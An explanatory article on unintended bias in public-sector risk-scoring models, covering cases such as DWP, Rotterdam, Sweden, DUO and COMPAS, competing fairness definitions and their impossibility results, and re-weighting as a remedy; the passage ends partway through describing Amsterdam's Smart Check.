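# Remedies for unintended bias in AI decision systems: re-weighting, constraints and their trade-offs

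## How a scoring system comes to treat groups differently

A decision system has unintended bias when it systematically treats groups of people differently and nobody intended it to. Much of the evidence from government concerns risk scoring, in which a statistical model estimates how likely each case is to contain an error or fraud, and officials look more closely at the cases with the highest estimates. France has scored and ranked millions of benefit recipients since 2010, according to *How We Investigated France’s Mass Profiling Machine* by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

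The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a fairly typical system. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to cover the wait for their first payment. In 2024–25 the department paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion. A model assesses requests before payment, using characteristics of the claim that the department does not disclose in detail. The model learns to predict a recorded outcome, called the label, which comes from what happened to earlier advances. It gives each new request a score, here the probability that the request is fraudulent, and requests above a threshold go to staff, as the barristers' magazine Counsel describes. An employee then approves or declines the payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of how the tool works, adds that the employee sees no score, does not know that a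 model sent the case, and also receives some requests from a random control group. The model is about three times as effective at finding fraud risk as random selection.

A person makes every decision, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) emphasises this. In October 2026 it told an MP that it does not use machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The following month, IBTimes UK reported that the department was testing a model to pick Universal Credit claims for review, again with staff deciding (*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026). But such a model still determines who gets extra scrutiny, and what that involves varies a good deal. For an honest claimant whose advance the DWP model flags, the median extra wait is one day. In Rotterdam, which used a welfare-fraud model from 2017 to 2021,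 scrutiny could mean a home visit in which investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, *Suspicion Machines Methodology*).

### Counting a model's mistakes

An invented example shows how to measure such a system. A benefits office scores 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, A and B. Errors appear in 300 applications from group A and 100 from group B, so the groups' base rates are 30% and 10%. In both groups, the model flags 70% of the applications that have an error and wrongly flags 20% of those that have none. A confusion matrix shows the four possible results for each group.

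| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, real error | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| Group A, no error | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| Group A, everyone | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |
| Group B, real error | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Group B, no error | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Group B, everyone | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Five rates follow from these counts.

| Rate | How to compute it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
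| Flag rate | flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 350/1,000 = 35% | 250/1,000 = 25% |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone without an error | 140/700 = 20% | 180/900 = 20% |
| False negative rate | missed errors ÷ everyone with an error | 90/300 = 30% | 30/100 = 30% |
| Precision | correctly flagged ÷ everyone flagged | 210/350 = 60% | 70/250 = 28% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 140/1,000 = 14% | 180/1,000 = 18% |

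Whether this model treats the groups alike depends on which row of the table is compared. An honest applicant has a 20% chance of being flagged in either group. But the model flags members of A more often overall, while 72% of flags in B are wrong, compared with 40% in A, and wrongly flagged people make up a larger share of group B. The model's two error rates are the same for both groups, so these gaps come entirely from the unequal base rates. Each of the common definitions of fairness requires one or more such rates to be equal across groups.

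An office working on live cases learns the truth only about the applications it checks, so the matrix's "not flagged" column stays empty unless the office also checks some cases at random. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency did so for a benefit paid to parents who stay home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* analyzed 6,129 investigations from 2017, 5,082 selected by the model and 1,047 at random. In the random cases, women made no more mistakes than men, but the model selected women more than 1.5 times as often. Among people who had made no mistake, the model wrongly flagged those of foreign background 2.4 times as often as those of Swedish background. Yet its precision, the share of flagged people who had made a mistake, was 1.2 times higher for people of foreign background, so critics and defenders of the model could each cite a measure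 that supports their view.

The agency did not dispute the analysis, but replied that a higher rate of wrongful selection is not a disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the final decision. That reply is weak if, as Lighthouse Reports found, the investigations can leave people without benefits they are entitled to.

### Where the distortions come from

In the hypothetical example, the two groups actually differed, and the model had the same error rates for both. Real systems also introduce distortions, many of them before training starts.

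Scoring systems often learn from past decisions, which serve as labels. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department's assessment of the tool's fairness, counts a referral as correct when an employee refused the advance, so refusal is a proxy for fraud. If staff have been quicker to refuse one group of claimants on the same evidence, those refusals will count as correct referrals, and a model trained on them will flag more claimants from that group. Hiding the score from employees protects against their trusting the model too much, but it does less about this problem because they still read the claimant's file.

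Outcomes can also be missing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a defendant whom a judge keeps in jail cannot miss a court date, so a model that predicts missed court dates has no outcome to learn from. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes the same gap in child protection, where some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are observed only for families that the agency chose to investigate. Researchers call outcomes recorded in this way selective labels. Suppose the office in the example has checked a random half of group A but only a random tenth of group B. It will have found 150 errors in A and 10 in B. If it treats every unchecked application as error-free, its records will contain fifteen times as many errors for A as for B, when the true ratio is three to one. A model trained on those records will direct even more checks to A,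 and the next year's records will be more skewed.

A label can be complete and accurate but still not measure what an agency wants to find. The Swedish agency was looking for deliberate fraud, but its investigation data showed only whether an application contained a mistake, not whether the mistake was intentional. To estimate the extent of fraud, it took a random sample in which 20.2% of applications had at least one wrongly paid day, and counted every application with two or more such days as fraud, though nobody had established that the parents meant to cheat. By that rule, nearly a quarter of the faulty applications were fraudulent, but with a cut-off of four days the figure falls to just over 6%. A model that predicts mistakes but is used to detect fraud will send fraud investigators to people who struggle with forms, and this one selected applicants without a university degree more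 than three times as often as graduates. The agency stopped using its risk model for the benefit in the summer of 2025, and the Swedish data protection regulator, IMY, closed its inquiry for that reason (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025).

Rotterdam's model went wrong because the city trained it on an unrepresentative sample of welfare recipients. The city had already investigated all of them, some chosen at random and others after anonymous tips or in "theme" investigations of groups such as all young men on welfare in one neighborhood. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, against 21% in a random sample of recipients. A representative set of the same size would have included about 880 people under 27, but this one included only 52. Age was by far the most important of the model's 315 inputs, and being young raised a person's score, even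 though the training data had so few young people. This is a general problem for minorities. The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation warned in its *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020) that small subgroups can suffer disproportionately high error rates.

An office must also choose a threshold, and it can easily base that choice on the wrong population. Rotterdam treated the top tenth of scores as high risk. Braun and colleagues calculated that cut-off from the training data, where scores run higher than among the city's actual recipients, and then gave everyone in the data the profile of a migrant mother. More than 26% scored above the cut-off. With a lower cut-off, closer to the one for the real welfare population, nearly 50% did. When one group's scores cluster just below a threshold, lowering it slightly can flag a large part of that group and hardly anyone else.

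### Why deleting the protected characteristic does not work

A model can treat groups differently even when race, sex or nationality is kept out of its inputs, because other inputs, called proxies, indirectly encode the missing attribute. Computer scientists call leaving the attribute out "fairness through unawareness", and Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls it naive for this reason. Suppose that three quarters of group A rent on short leases and only one quarter of group B do. A model that never sees anyone's group flags 40% of the applicants on short leases and 20% of the rest. It therefore flags 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 20% = 35% of group A and 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 20% = 25% of group B, which are the flag rates in the table above.

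Even a formula far simpler than machine learning can treat groups differently, as one used by the Dutch student-finance agency DUO did. From 2012 to 2023, DUO checked whether students who drew the grant for living away from their parents really did so. It selected many of them using a risk score based on type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) used a clustering program to sort 214,599 students from 2014 into groups that the formula rated high-risk at different rates, then used national statistics to estimate how many in each group had a non-European migration background. In one group, largely vocational students living close to their parents, the formula rated 50% as high-risk, and an estimated 41% had a non-European migration background. In another, made up entirely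 of university students, most of them living far from their parents, the figures were 3% and 10%.

The auditors compared flag rates rather than error rates because DUO knew the true outcome for only 3,179 of 298,882 students across the two years they studied. European law treats a neutral rule with such effects as indirect discrimination unless it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. In 2024 the Dutch government apologized and announced €61 million in compensation.

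In Rotterdam, the journalists measured how much of a gap came from other inputs. Parents appeared above the threshold 1.7 times as often as their share of the data would predict. Braun and colleagues then scored the whole dataset twice, once with everyone recorded as childless and once with everyone recorded as a parent, leaving all else unchanged. In this test, parents of one child were over-represented by a factor of 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from variables associated with having children, such as having been in a relationship, and deleting the variable for children would not have removed it. The city changed its selection of variables four times before abandoning the model in 2021.

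Leaving nationality out of the DWP model also did not equalize flag rates. The IMA (2026), the watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, received assurances after discussions and a site visit that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. In 2024–25 the model nonetheless flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, while staff refused flagged requests from both groups at an equivalent rate. This equal precision does not prove the extra flags unjustified, but DWP took the mismatch between flag and refusal rates as one reason to retrain the model.

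The analysis measured only one protected characteristic, age, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered the optional equality questions. An office that holds no data on a characteristic cannot easily tell whether its model disadvantages people who share it.

### Where a remedy can act

*AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, traces bias to every stage of a project, from the choice of problem to daily use. A remedy can also act at any stage.

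An office can improve the data by checking more cases at random, so that the labels cover people whom earlier officials ignored. It can also re-weight existing examples, giving some more influence than others until group and label are no longer associated, as Amsterdam did for a welfare check. During training, it can add a fairness constraint, which limits a measured gap, such as the ten points between the flag rates of A and B, while the software optimizes the model for its main goal. Or it can leave the finished model unchanged and adjust the output by shifting scores or using a different threshold for one group, which is known as post-processing.

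Remedies such as re-weighting and constraints don't help much if the model predicts the wrong thing. An office may do better to change the target, for example from any mistake on a form to a large overpayment. It may also do better to drop an input such as fluency in Dutch, which Rotterdam came to regard as an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

The people and rules around the model can also affect how it treats groups. The *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* argued that the question is whether the whole decision process is biased, and that examining the algorithm alone cannot answer it. DWP's practice of hiding the score from its staff is one example of a rule around the model. Another is the Swedish agency's written procedure for testing its models, which sends a model that fails both statistical tests for some group to the legal department, which may still allow its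 use.

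## Fairness definitions and why they conflict: the COMPAS dispute

A model can have the same error rates for two groups and still be far less precise for one of them, as in the invented benefits office. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, had the opposite pattern. In 2016 it set off a public dispute over which comparison matters. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants filled in a questionnaire when they arrived at the jail. The software converted their answers into scores from 1 to 10, which the county used mainly to decide whom to hold until trial.

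In *Machine Bias*, a 2016 ProPublica investigation, Angwin, Larson and colleagues concluded that COMPAS scores were biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, reanalyzed the data and rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. Each side was correct under the fairness measure it had chosen.

### Two readings of one table

ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. Its reporters matched these people to court records by name and date of birth; in a sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but ignored traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They treated a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, as a flag. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the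 COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the resulting counts.

| | Flagged (5–10) | Not flagged (1–4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, new arrest | 1,369 | 532 | 1,901 |
| Black, no new arrest | 805 | 990 | 1,795 |
| White, new arrest | 505 | 461 | 966 |
| White, no new arrest | 349 | 1,139 | 1,488 |

ProPublica compared defendants with the same outcome. Among those with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488) as higher risk. Among those with a new arrest, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. Its mistakes therefore tended to count against Black defendants and in favor of white ones.

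Northpointe compared defendants who had the same rating. Among those flagged, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again, so a flag was about equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica accepted this in its reply to the company, but said the disparity lay in the roughly 40% of predictions that were wrong.

Some critics objected that ProPublica had set the cut-off too low. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that the error rates for Black and white defendants still differed considerably at a cut-off of 7. Differences in criminal record did not fully account for the gap either. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge.

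*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had made an important error in its two-year datasets by keeping too many people who reoffended. This inflates the recorded base rates and, with them, the precision figures. It affects the error rates much less, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

### What the definitions require

Demographic parity requires a model to flag the same share of each group. Its supporters usually believe that a burden or benefit should fall equally on all groups whatever the records show, perhaps because they distrust the records. Chouldechova considers it well suited to hiring and university admissions, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

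Equalized odds requires the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in every group. The moral idea is that people who behaved alike should face the same risk of a mistake. Honest members of one group who receive higher scores than honest members of another have "done nothing to warrant these higher scores" (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*).

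Equal precision, also called predictive parity, requires flags to be correct equally often in each group. Its rationale is that officials should need equally strong evidence before they act against anyone.

Calibration applies the same idea to every score, not only to people above a threshold. If a 7 means a higher risk for one group than for another, an official has a reason to treat two people with the same score differently. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race in Broward County, but not by sex. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) found that fewer than half of the women who scored 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men, and that a woman with a 7 was about as likely to reoffend as a man with a 5. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which the county did not use.

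A calibrated score can still give unequal precision between groups. Suppose flagged people have scores of either 50% or 90%, and both scores are accurate in both groups. If half of the flagged people in one group score 90%, precision in that group is 70%. If only a quarter of those in the other group score 90%, precision there is 60%.

The table sets the invented office beside COMPAS. It leaves out calibration, which compares outcomes at each score.

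| Definition | Rate that must be equal | Benefits office, A and B | COMPAS, Black and white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Flag rate | 35% and 25% | 59% and 35% |
| Equalized odds | False positive rate | 20% and 20% | 45% and 23% |
| Equalized odds | False negative rate | 30% and 30% | 28% and 48% |
| Equal precision | Precision | 60% and 28% | 63% and 59% |

The office's model satisfies equalized odds but not equal precision. COMPAS comes close to equal precision but fails equalized odds. Amsterdam chose a different measure, the false positive share, for its welfare check.

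### Why a model cannot satisfy them all

Chouldechova showed that the pattern in COMPAS was no accident. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The model correctly flags p × N × (1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. Precision, which she abbreviates as PPV, fixes how many wrong flags accompany these correct ones. At 60% precision, for example, there are 40 wrong flags for every 60 correct ones, so the number of wrong flags is the number of correct flags times (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate, FPR:

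FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, the last two factors are the same for both groups, so their false positive rates must differ whenever their base rates do.

In the benefits office, p/(1 − p) is 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 for group A and 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 for group B. The office's model has equal error rates, which forces precision in B down to 28%. Suppose the office instead requires the model to have 60% precision and find 70% of the errors in both groups. The false positive rate is then 0.43 × 0.67 × 0.7 = 20% in A and 0.11 × 0.67 × 0.7 = about 5% in B, so an honest member of A would be nearly four times as likely to face a check as an honest member of B. The office would also need a better model for B, one that makes about 47 wrong flags instead of 180 without missing more errors.

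The office could equalize precision and false positive rates if it let the false negative rates diverge, but the gap would be large. With 60% precision and a 5% false positive rate in both groups, the model would find 70% of the errors in B and only about 18% of those in A. In a similar calculation for COMPAS, Chouldechova found that giving Black defendants the same false positive rate as white defendants, while holding precision at 59%, would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28% to around 70%. She suggests that it may be better in at least some cases to accept unequal precision and equalize both error rates, which different cut-offs for the two groups can achieve.

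She also showed how the gap in false positive rates could affect punishment. If every flagged defendant receives the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum, the average penalties of the two groups' non-reoffenders differ by that gap times the difference between the maximum and minimum. With the COMPAS gap of 21 percentage points and a maximum penalty one year longer than the minimum, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months longer on average than their white counterparts. The same gap would mean something different if a high score led to help, such as a place on a support program.

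Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related theorem about scores, without a threshold. Their three conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups among people who have the outcome, and the same average score in both groups among people who do not. The last two are the counterpart of equalized odds for scores. A scoring method can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

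The core of the proof takes two equations. If scores are calibrated probabilities, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome. Let x be the average score of honest applicants and y the average score of applicants with an error, both the same in A and B. For the benefits office this gives:

700x + 300y = 300

900x + 100y = 100

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so prediction must be perfect, with every honest applicant scoring 0% and every applicant with an error scoring 100%. If the groups had equal base rates, the two equations would describe the same line and have many solutions, including the useless one of giving everyone the same score.

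Demographic parity also conflicts with the other definitions. Calibrated scores average 30% in A and 10% in B, so they cannot also satisfy parity in average scores. If both error rates are equal across the groups, flag rates can be equal only if the model flags honest applicants as often as those with errors. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that their result holds for any method of assigning scores, including human judgment, so an agency cannot avoid the conflict by replacing its model with caseworkers.

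### How close a model can come

These results concern exact equality, which few agencies need. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a method which nearly meets all three conditions must have nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but that result doesn't specify how near. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives an explicit limit. Suppose the benefits office had calibrated scores that missed the true outcome, counted as 0 or 1, by 0.3 on average in group A. The base rates differ by 0.2, so the groups' average scores would have to differ by at least 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points, either among honest applicants or among those with errors. Halving the average miss would halve this minimum, so a more accurate model reduces the conflict.

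Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, are more optimistic. They allowed false positive rates, false negative rates and precision to differ slightly between groups, and counted by computer the combinations of rates that remained possible across a grid of base rates. They found 3,640 combinations with no tolerance, all at equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. A tolerance of 5 points was generally enough when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes when they differed by up to 20.

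Bell and colleagues then turned to real data on exams, loans, diabetes, employment and other subjects. For each of 32 combinations of dataset, outcome and protected characteristic, they looked for a list of people to flag that kept all three rates close across groups without reducing precision. They found at least one for all but three combinations. The search program used everyone's true outcome, so its success proves only that such lists exist. The researchers leave open how to train a model that would find one before the outcomes are known.

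Low base rates make the task harder, which matters for fraud detection. In data on a Ukrainian-language exam, where the outcome occurred for 4% of girls and 11% of boys, no list of any size worked. In American data on commuting times, the base rates of racial groups differed by as much as 21 percentage points but were closer to one half, and lists covering from 5% to 55% of people worked. Dividing people by both race and sex never narrows the largest gap in base rates and may widen it, so checking more groups tends to leave fewer solutions.

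Short lists make the tolerance easier to meet, partly because it is defined as a difference between false positive rates. If the benefits office keeps precision at 60% in both groups and finds only 20% of errors, its false positive rates fall to 5.7% for A and 1.5% for B. The gap is within 5 points, but an honest member of A is still almost four times as likely to face a check as an honest member of B. An agency that flags few people should look at the ratio of the rates as well as the difference.

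The usefulness of a tolerance also depends on the size of the group. If a group has only 50 honest applicants, chance alone could move a measured false positive rate of 20% by about 11 points in either direction. Ferrara proposes a statistical test that adapts to the size of each group and identifies groups too small for any conclusion. He found that measured gaps in small groups are often noise, and that a fixed tolerance can miss real disparities in large groups.

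Other researchers have changed the problem instead of relaxing it. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) recounts that Reich and Vijaykumar showed an agency can require both calibrated scores and equal error rates in the decisions based on them. This is consistent with Chouldechova's identity because precision can still differ between groups. The same paper examines predictions of quantities, such as the amount of an overpayment, and finds that the conflict remains under some conditions and disappears under others.

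An agency that cares most about equal precision can also start from calibrated scores. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) gives a method for turning them into decisions that are correct equally often in each group, both among people flagged and among people passed over. If the scores are slightly miscalibrated, the gaps between groups are at most twice the largest calibration error, so scores calibrated to within 3 percentage points would keep each gap within 6 points.

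The theorems also treat base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that, in a model where people change their behavior in response to the decision rule, a well-chosen rule can achieve both equal error rates and equal precision. By Chouldechova's identity, an imperfect rule can do so only if the base rates end up equal. Deliberate fraud might respond to the risk of detection, but honest mistakes on a complicated form probably would not.

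### Are error rates the right thing to compare?

Corbett-Davies and Goel think the theorems matter less than they seem to, because the conflicting definitions are poor measures of fairness. Suppose a court knows each defendant's true risk and detains everybody above 25%, whatever their race. If one group has more people far above that line and the other has more people just below it, their error rates will differ even though every individual faces the same standard. They argue that discrimination concerns the standard applied at the margin, whereas error rates average over everyone, including people far from the margin. They call this mismatch the problem of infra-marginality.

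Corbett-Davies and Goel examined the risk of violent reoffending in Broward County, where 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for a violent offense. A 25% risk threshold for detention means accepting the detention of four people to prevent one violent crime. Equalizing false positive rates would require a threshold of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. Some white defendants would then stay in jail while Black defendants with a higher estimated risk went free. If violent crime mostly harms people in the offender's own community, the higher threshold would also hurt Black residents. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that both groups could be better off without a requirement to equalize false positive rates.

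Equal error rates can also hide a worse model. Corbett-Davies and Goel merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants and gave them the same average score, which lowered the false positive rate. By the time it matched the rate for white defendants, the chance that the score ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender had dropped from 76% to 57% (guessing would give 50%).

Calibration can be abused in a similar way. A bank that wanted to turn away Black applicants could score everyone by neighborhood alone and ignore income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each neighborhood defaulted equally often, the scores would be calibrated, and the bank could use them to refuse creditworthy people in poorer areas.

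These examples show that a gap in error rates is weak evidence of a double standard. But an innocent person can still object if innocent members of their group are detained or checked more often than those of other groups. A single threshold holds that person to the same standard as everyone else, but its mistakes still do more harm to one group.

The argument for a single threshold also depends on accurate risk estimates, and evaluations of COMPAS used arrests, an imperfect record of crime. Chouldechova cites national statistics in which police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose half of each group reoffends, but police catch 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other. The recorded base rates would be 40% and 30%. A tool calibrated to arrests would then overstate the difference in behavior between the groups, and a single threshold would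 lead to more detentions in the group that police watch more closely. Measured by actual reoffending, the base rates would be equal, so the theorems would no longer apply.

Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge this problem, which they call label bias, and see no easy solution. Their example uses violent offenses partly because researchers believe that arrests for those are less distorted than arrests for minor drug crimes. A court cannot directly observe unsolved crimes, but a benefits office can check a random sample of claims and estimate the base rates itself. In Sweden, such a sample showed that unequal base rates could not explain why the model selected women more often.

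### Individual and causal definitions

All the definitions so far compare averages across groups. Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed, instead requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Kleinberg and colleagues describe it as a stronger notion than their own, but it requires a task-specific measure of similarity, which someone outside the model has to supply. A benefits office would have to decide, for example, whether two claimants with the same income but different housing arrangements count as similar.

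Causal definitions concern how a protected characteristic influences a decision. The best known, counterfactual fairness, requires that a person receive the same decision they would have received had they belonged to another group. The journalists' test in Rotterdam changed only the recorded number of children. A causal test would also change whatever follows from having children, such as a person's work history, so it would need a theory of which inputs depend on which. Some versions block only the influences that the designers consider illegitimate, and the designers must then defend that choice too. Causal definitions may not avoid the earlier conflicts. Bell and colleagues cite Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), who argue that counterfactual fairness is basically demographic parity, which a calibrated score cannot satisfy when base rates differ.

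## Re-weighting the training data: Amsterdam's welfare check

Once an agency has chosen a definition of fairness, it can use re-weighting to build a model that comes closer to meeting that definition. Before training starts, developers give some past cases more influence than others. They do not change labels or remove inputs, and the finished model does not need data on anyone's group. Amsterdam used re-weighting on Smart Check, the city's model for screening welfare applications. The correction worked on test data but not in live use.

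### How the weights work

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, gave the best-known formula. Each training example receives a weight that depends only on its group and its label:

w(group, label) = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The top of the fraction is the share of examples that would have this combination if group and label were unrelated. The bottom is the share that actually has it. Combinations rarer than expected get a weight above 1, and more common ones get a weight below 1.

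In the invented benefits office, each group makes up half of the 2,000 applicants, and 400 applications (20%) contain an error. If errors were unrelated to group, 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of all applicants would be group A members with an error in their application. The actual share is 15%, so each of these applications gets a weight of 0.10/0.15 = 0.67.

| Group and label | Applicants | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted count |
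|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, error | 300 | 10% | 15% | 0.67 | 200 |
| A, no error | 700 | 40% | 35% | 1.14 | 800 |
| B, error | 100 | 10% | 5% | 2.00 | 200 |
| B, no error | 900 | 40% | 45% | 0.89 | 800 |

In the weighted data, 200 out of 1,000 applications in each group have an error, so the error rate is 20% in both.

The weights take effect through the loss, a number that measures how far a model's scores are from the labels. Training software normally looks for the model with the smallest total loss. With re-weighting, it multiplies each example's loss by its weight before adding them up:

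total loss = sum of w(group, label) × loss(score, label)

Training now penalizes a low score for an application with an error three times as heavily if the applicant belongs to B rather than A (2.00 against 0.67). It penalizes a high score for an honest applicant about 1.3 times as heavily if the applicant belongs to A rather than B.

Re-weighting weakens proxies. Suppose again that three quarters of group A and one quarter of group B rent on short leases, and that lease type is unrelated to errors within each group. A model trained only on lease type will learn from the unweighted data that short leases are riskier, with an error rate of 25% against 15% for other leases, because more of the people on short leases belong to A. In the weighted data both rates are 20%, so lease type no longer helps the model predict errors. An input that predicts errors within each group, such as a missing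 payslip, remains useful.

Kamiran and Calders tested several ways of adjusting training data. On American census data, a decision tree that predicted high incomes favored men by 16.5 percentage points, and the gap was still 16.7 points after they deleted sex from the inputs. A variant of re-weighting that duplicates or removes borderline examples instead of weighting them cut the gap to 3.3 points and lowered accuracy from 86.05% to 84.3%. Plain re-weighting kept accuracy high but generally did less well than changing some labels.

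If the labels are correct, equalizing flag rates reduces accuracy. Kamiran and Calders proved that a perfect model which keeps its total number of flags constant must lose accuracy equal to 2 × (share of people in A) × (share in B) × (the gap it closes). For the benefits office, that is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 20 = 10 percentage points. The model would have to leave 100 real errors in A unflagged and flag 100 honest people in B. Re-weighting is therefore easiest to defend when an agency believes that biased decisions produced the difference in its records. One of their examples is an employment bureau whose past clients favored white men for senior posts.

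### What the weights leave unequal

The formula is designed to equalize flag rates across groups, which is demographic parity, and doesn't include error rates. Everyone with the same group and label gets the same weight, so re-weighting changes how much each of the four combinations of group and label counts in training but leaves people's features unchanged.

Suppose that irregular income appears in 60% of applications with an error in both groups, but in 40% of honest applications from A and only 20% of those from B. In the weighted data, people with an irregular income have a 33% risk of an error and everyone else has a 12.5% risk. With or without the weights, a model that uses only this input and a threshold of 25% flags everyone with an irregular income, including 40% of honest applicants in A and 20% in B.

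Re-weighting does not guarantee even equal flag rates, because the weights do not apply to new applicants. A model that catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of honest applicants in both groups would flag 30% of each group in the weighted data, but 35% of A and 25% of B among real applicants.

### Flexible models and newer ways of choosing weights

Weights tend to matter less when a model is very flexible. A simple model can't fit every example, so the weights influence which ones it fits best. A very flexible model may fit almost every training example closely, and doubling the weight on an example whose loss is already near zero changes little.

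Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, tested random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on eleven datasets. They scored each weighting method on the quality of the range of trade-offs it offered between predictive performance and fairness. The Kamiran and Calders weights did not differ significantly from equal weights, whether fairness was measured by demographic parity or by a measure based on false negative rates.

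Saini and colleagues got better results by searching for the weights. Their program starts with 20 random sets of weights, trains a model with each, and scores it on performance and fairness. It then combines and slightly alters the best sets and repeats the process for 50 generations, so choosing the weights takes 1,000 rounds of model evaluation. The evolved weights beat both alternatives on ten of the eleven datasets when the goals were accuracy and demographic parity, but on only two when the goals were accuracy and similar false negative rates. Saini and colleagues warn that a model can sometimes improve demographic parity by making predictions worse for everyone, so part of the apparent advantage may not be a useful improvement.

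Another approach gives each training example its own weight. *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how removing an example would change the model's loss on each group, then reduces the weight of examples whose removal would help the disadvantaged group and hurt the other. One version reduces these weights equally, and another reduces each by a different amount, within limits on how much predictive performance may fall. With logistic regression, a simple and fairly inflexible model, the second version cut the gap between groups by more than half in 19 of 28 combinations of dataset and fairness measure. Yang and colleagues report that the method also works well on deep neural networks, and say that some comparable methods cannot guarantee this.

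Unlike the older formula, these methods can target error rates directly. But they learn from the same recorded labels, so they can't correct a label that is wrong for everyone, and they can measure fairness only on the cases an agency already has.

### How Amsterdam designed Smart Check

Until 2007, Amsterdam's welfare department visited the home of every applicant. Caseworkers later began deciding which applications looked suspicious enough to send to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit them unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), reported jointly by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

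The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworkers' first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those it did. It also hoped to spare people from debt, since anyone who receives too much welfare must pay it back. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes preventing debt as the main aim, ahead of catching as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

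Smart Check used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes. An older Amsterdam scorecard had used education, neighborhood, parenthood and sex.

The model was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for most inputs and adds up their contributions, so an official can see how much a person's assets or addresses raised the score. It learned from about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the case had been worth investigating. The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to *Researchworthiness*, the tool's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one enforcement employee checked whether the case merited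 an investigation, another carried it out, and a third person in a different department decided on the benefit.

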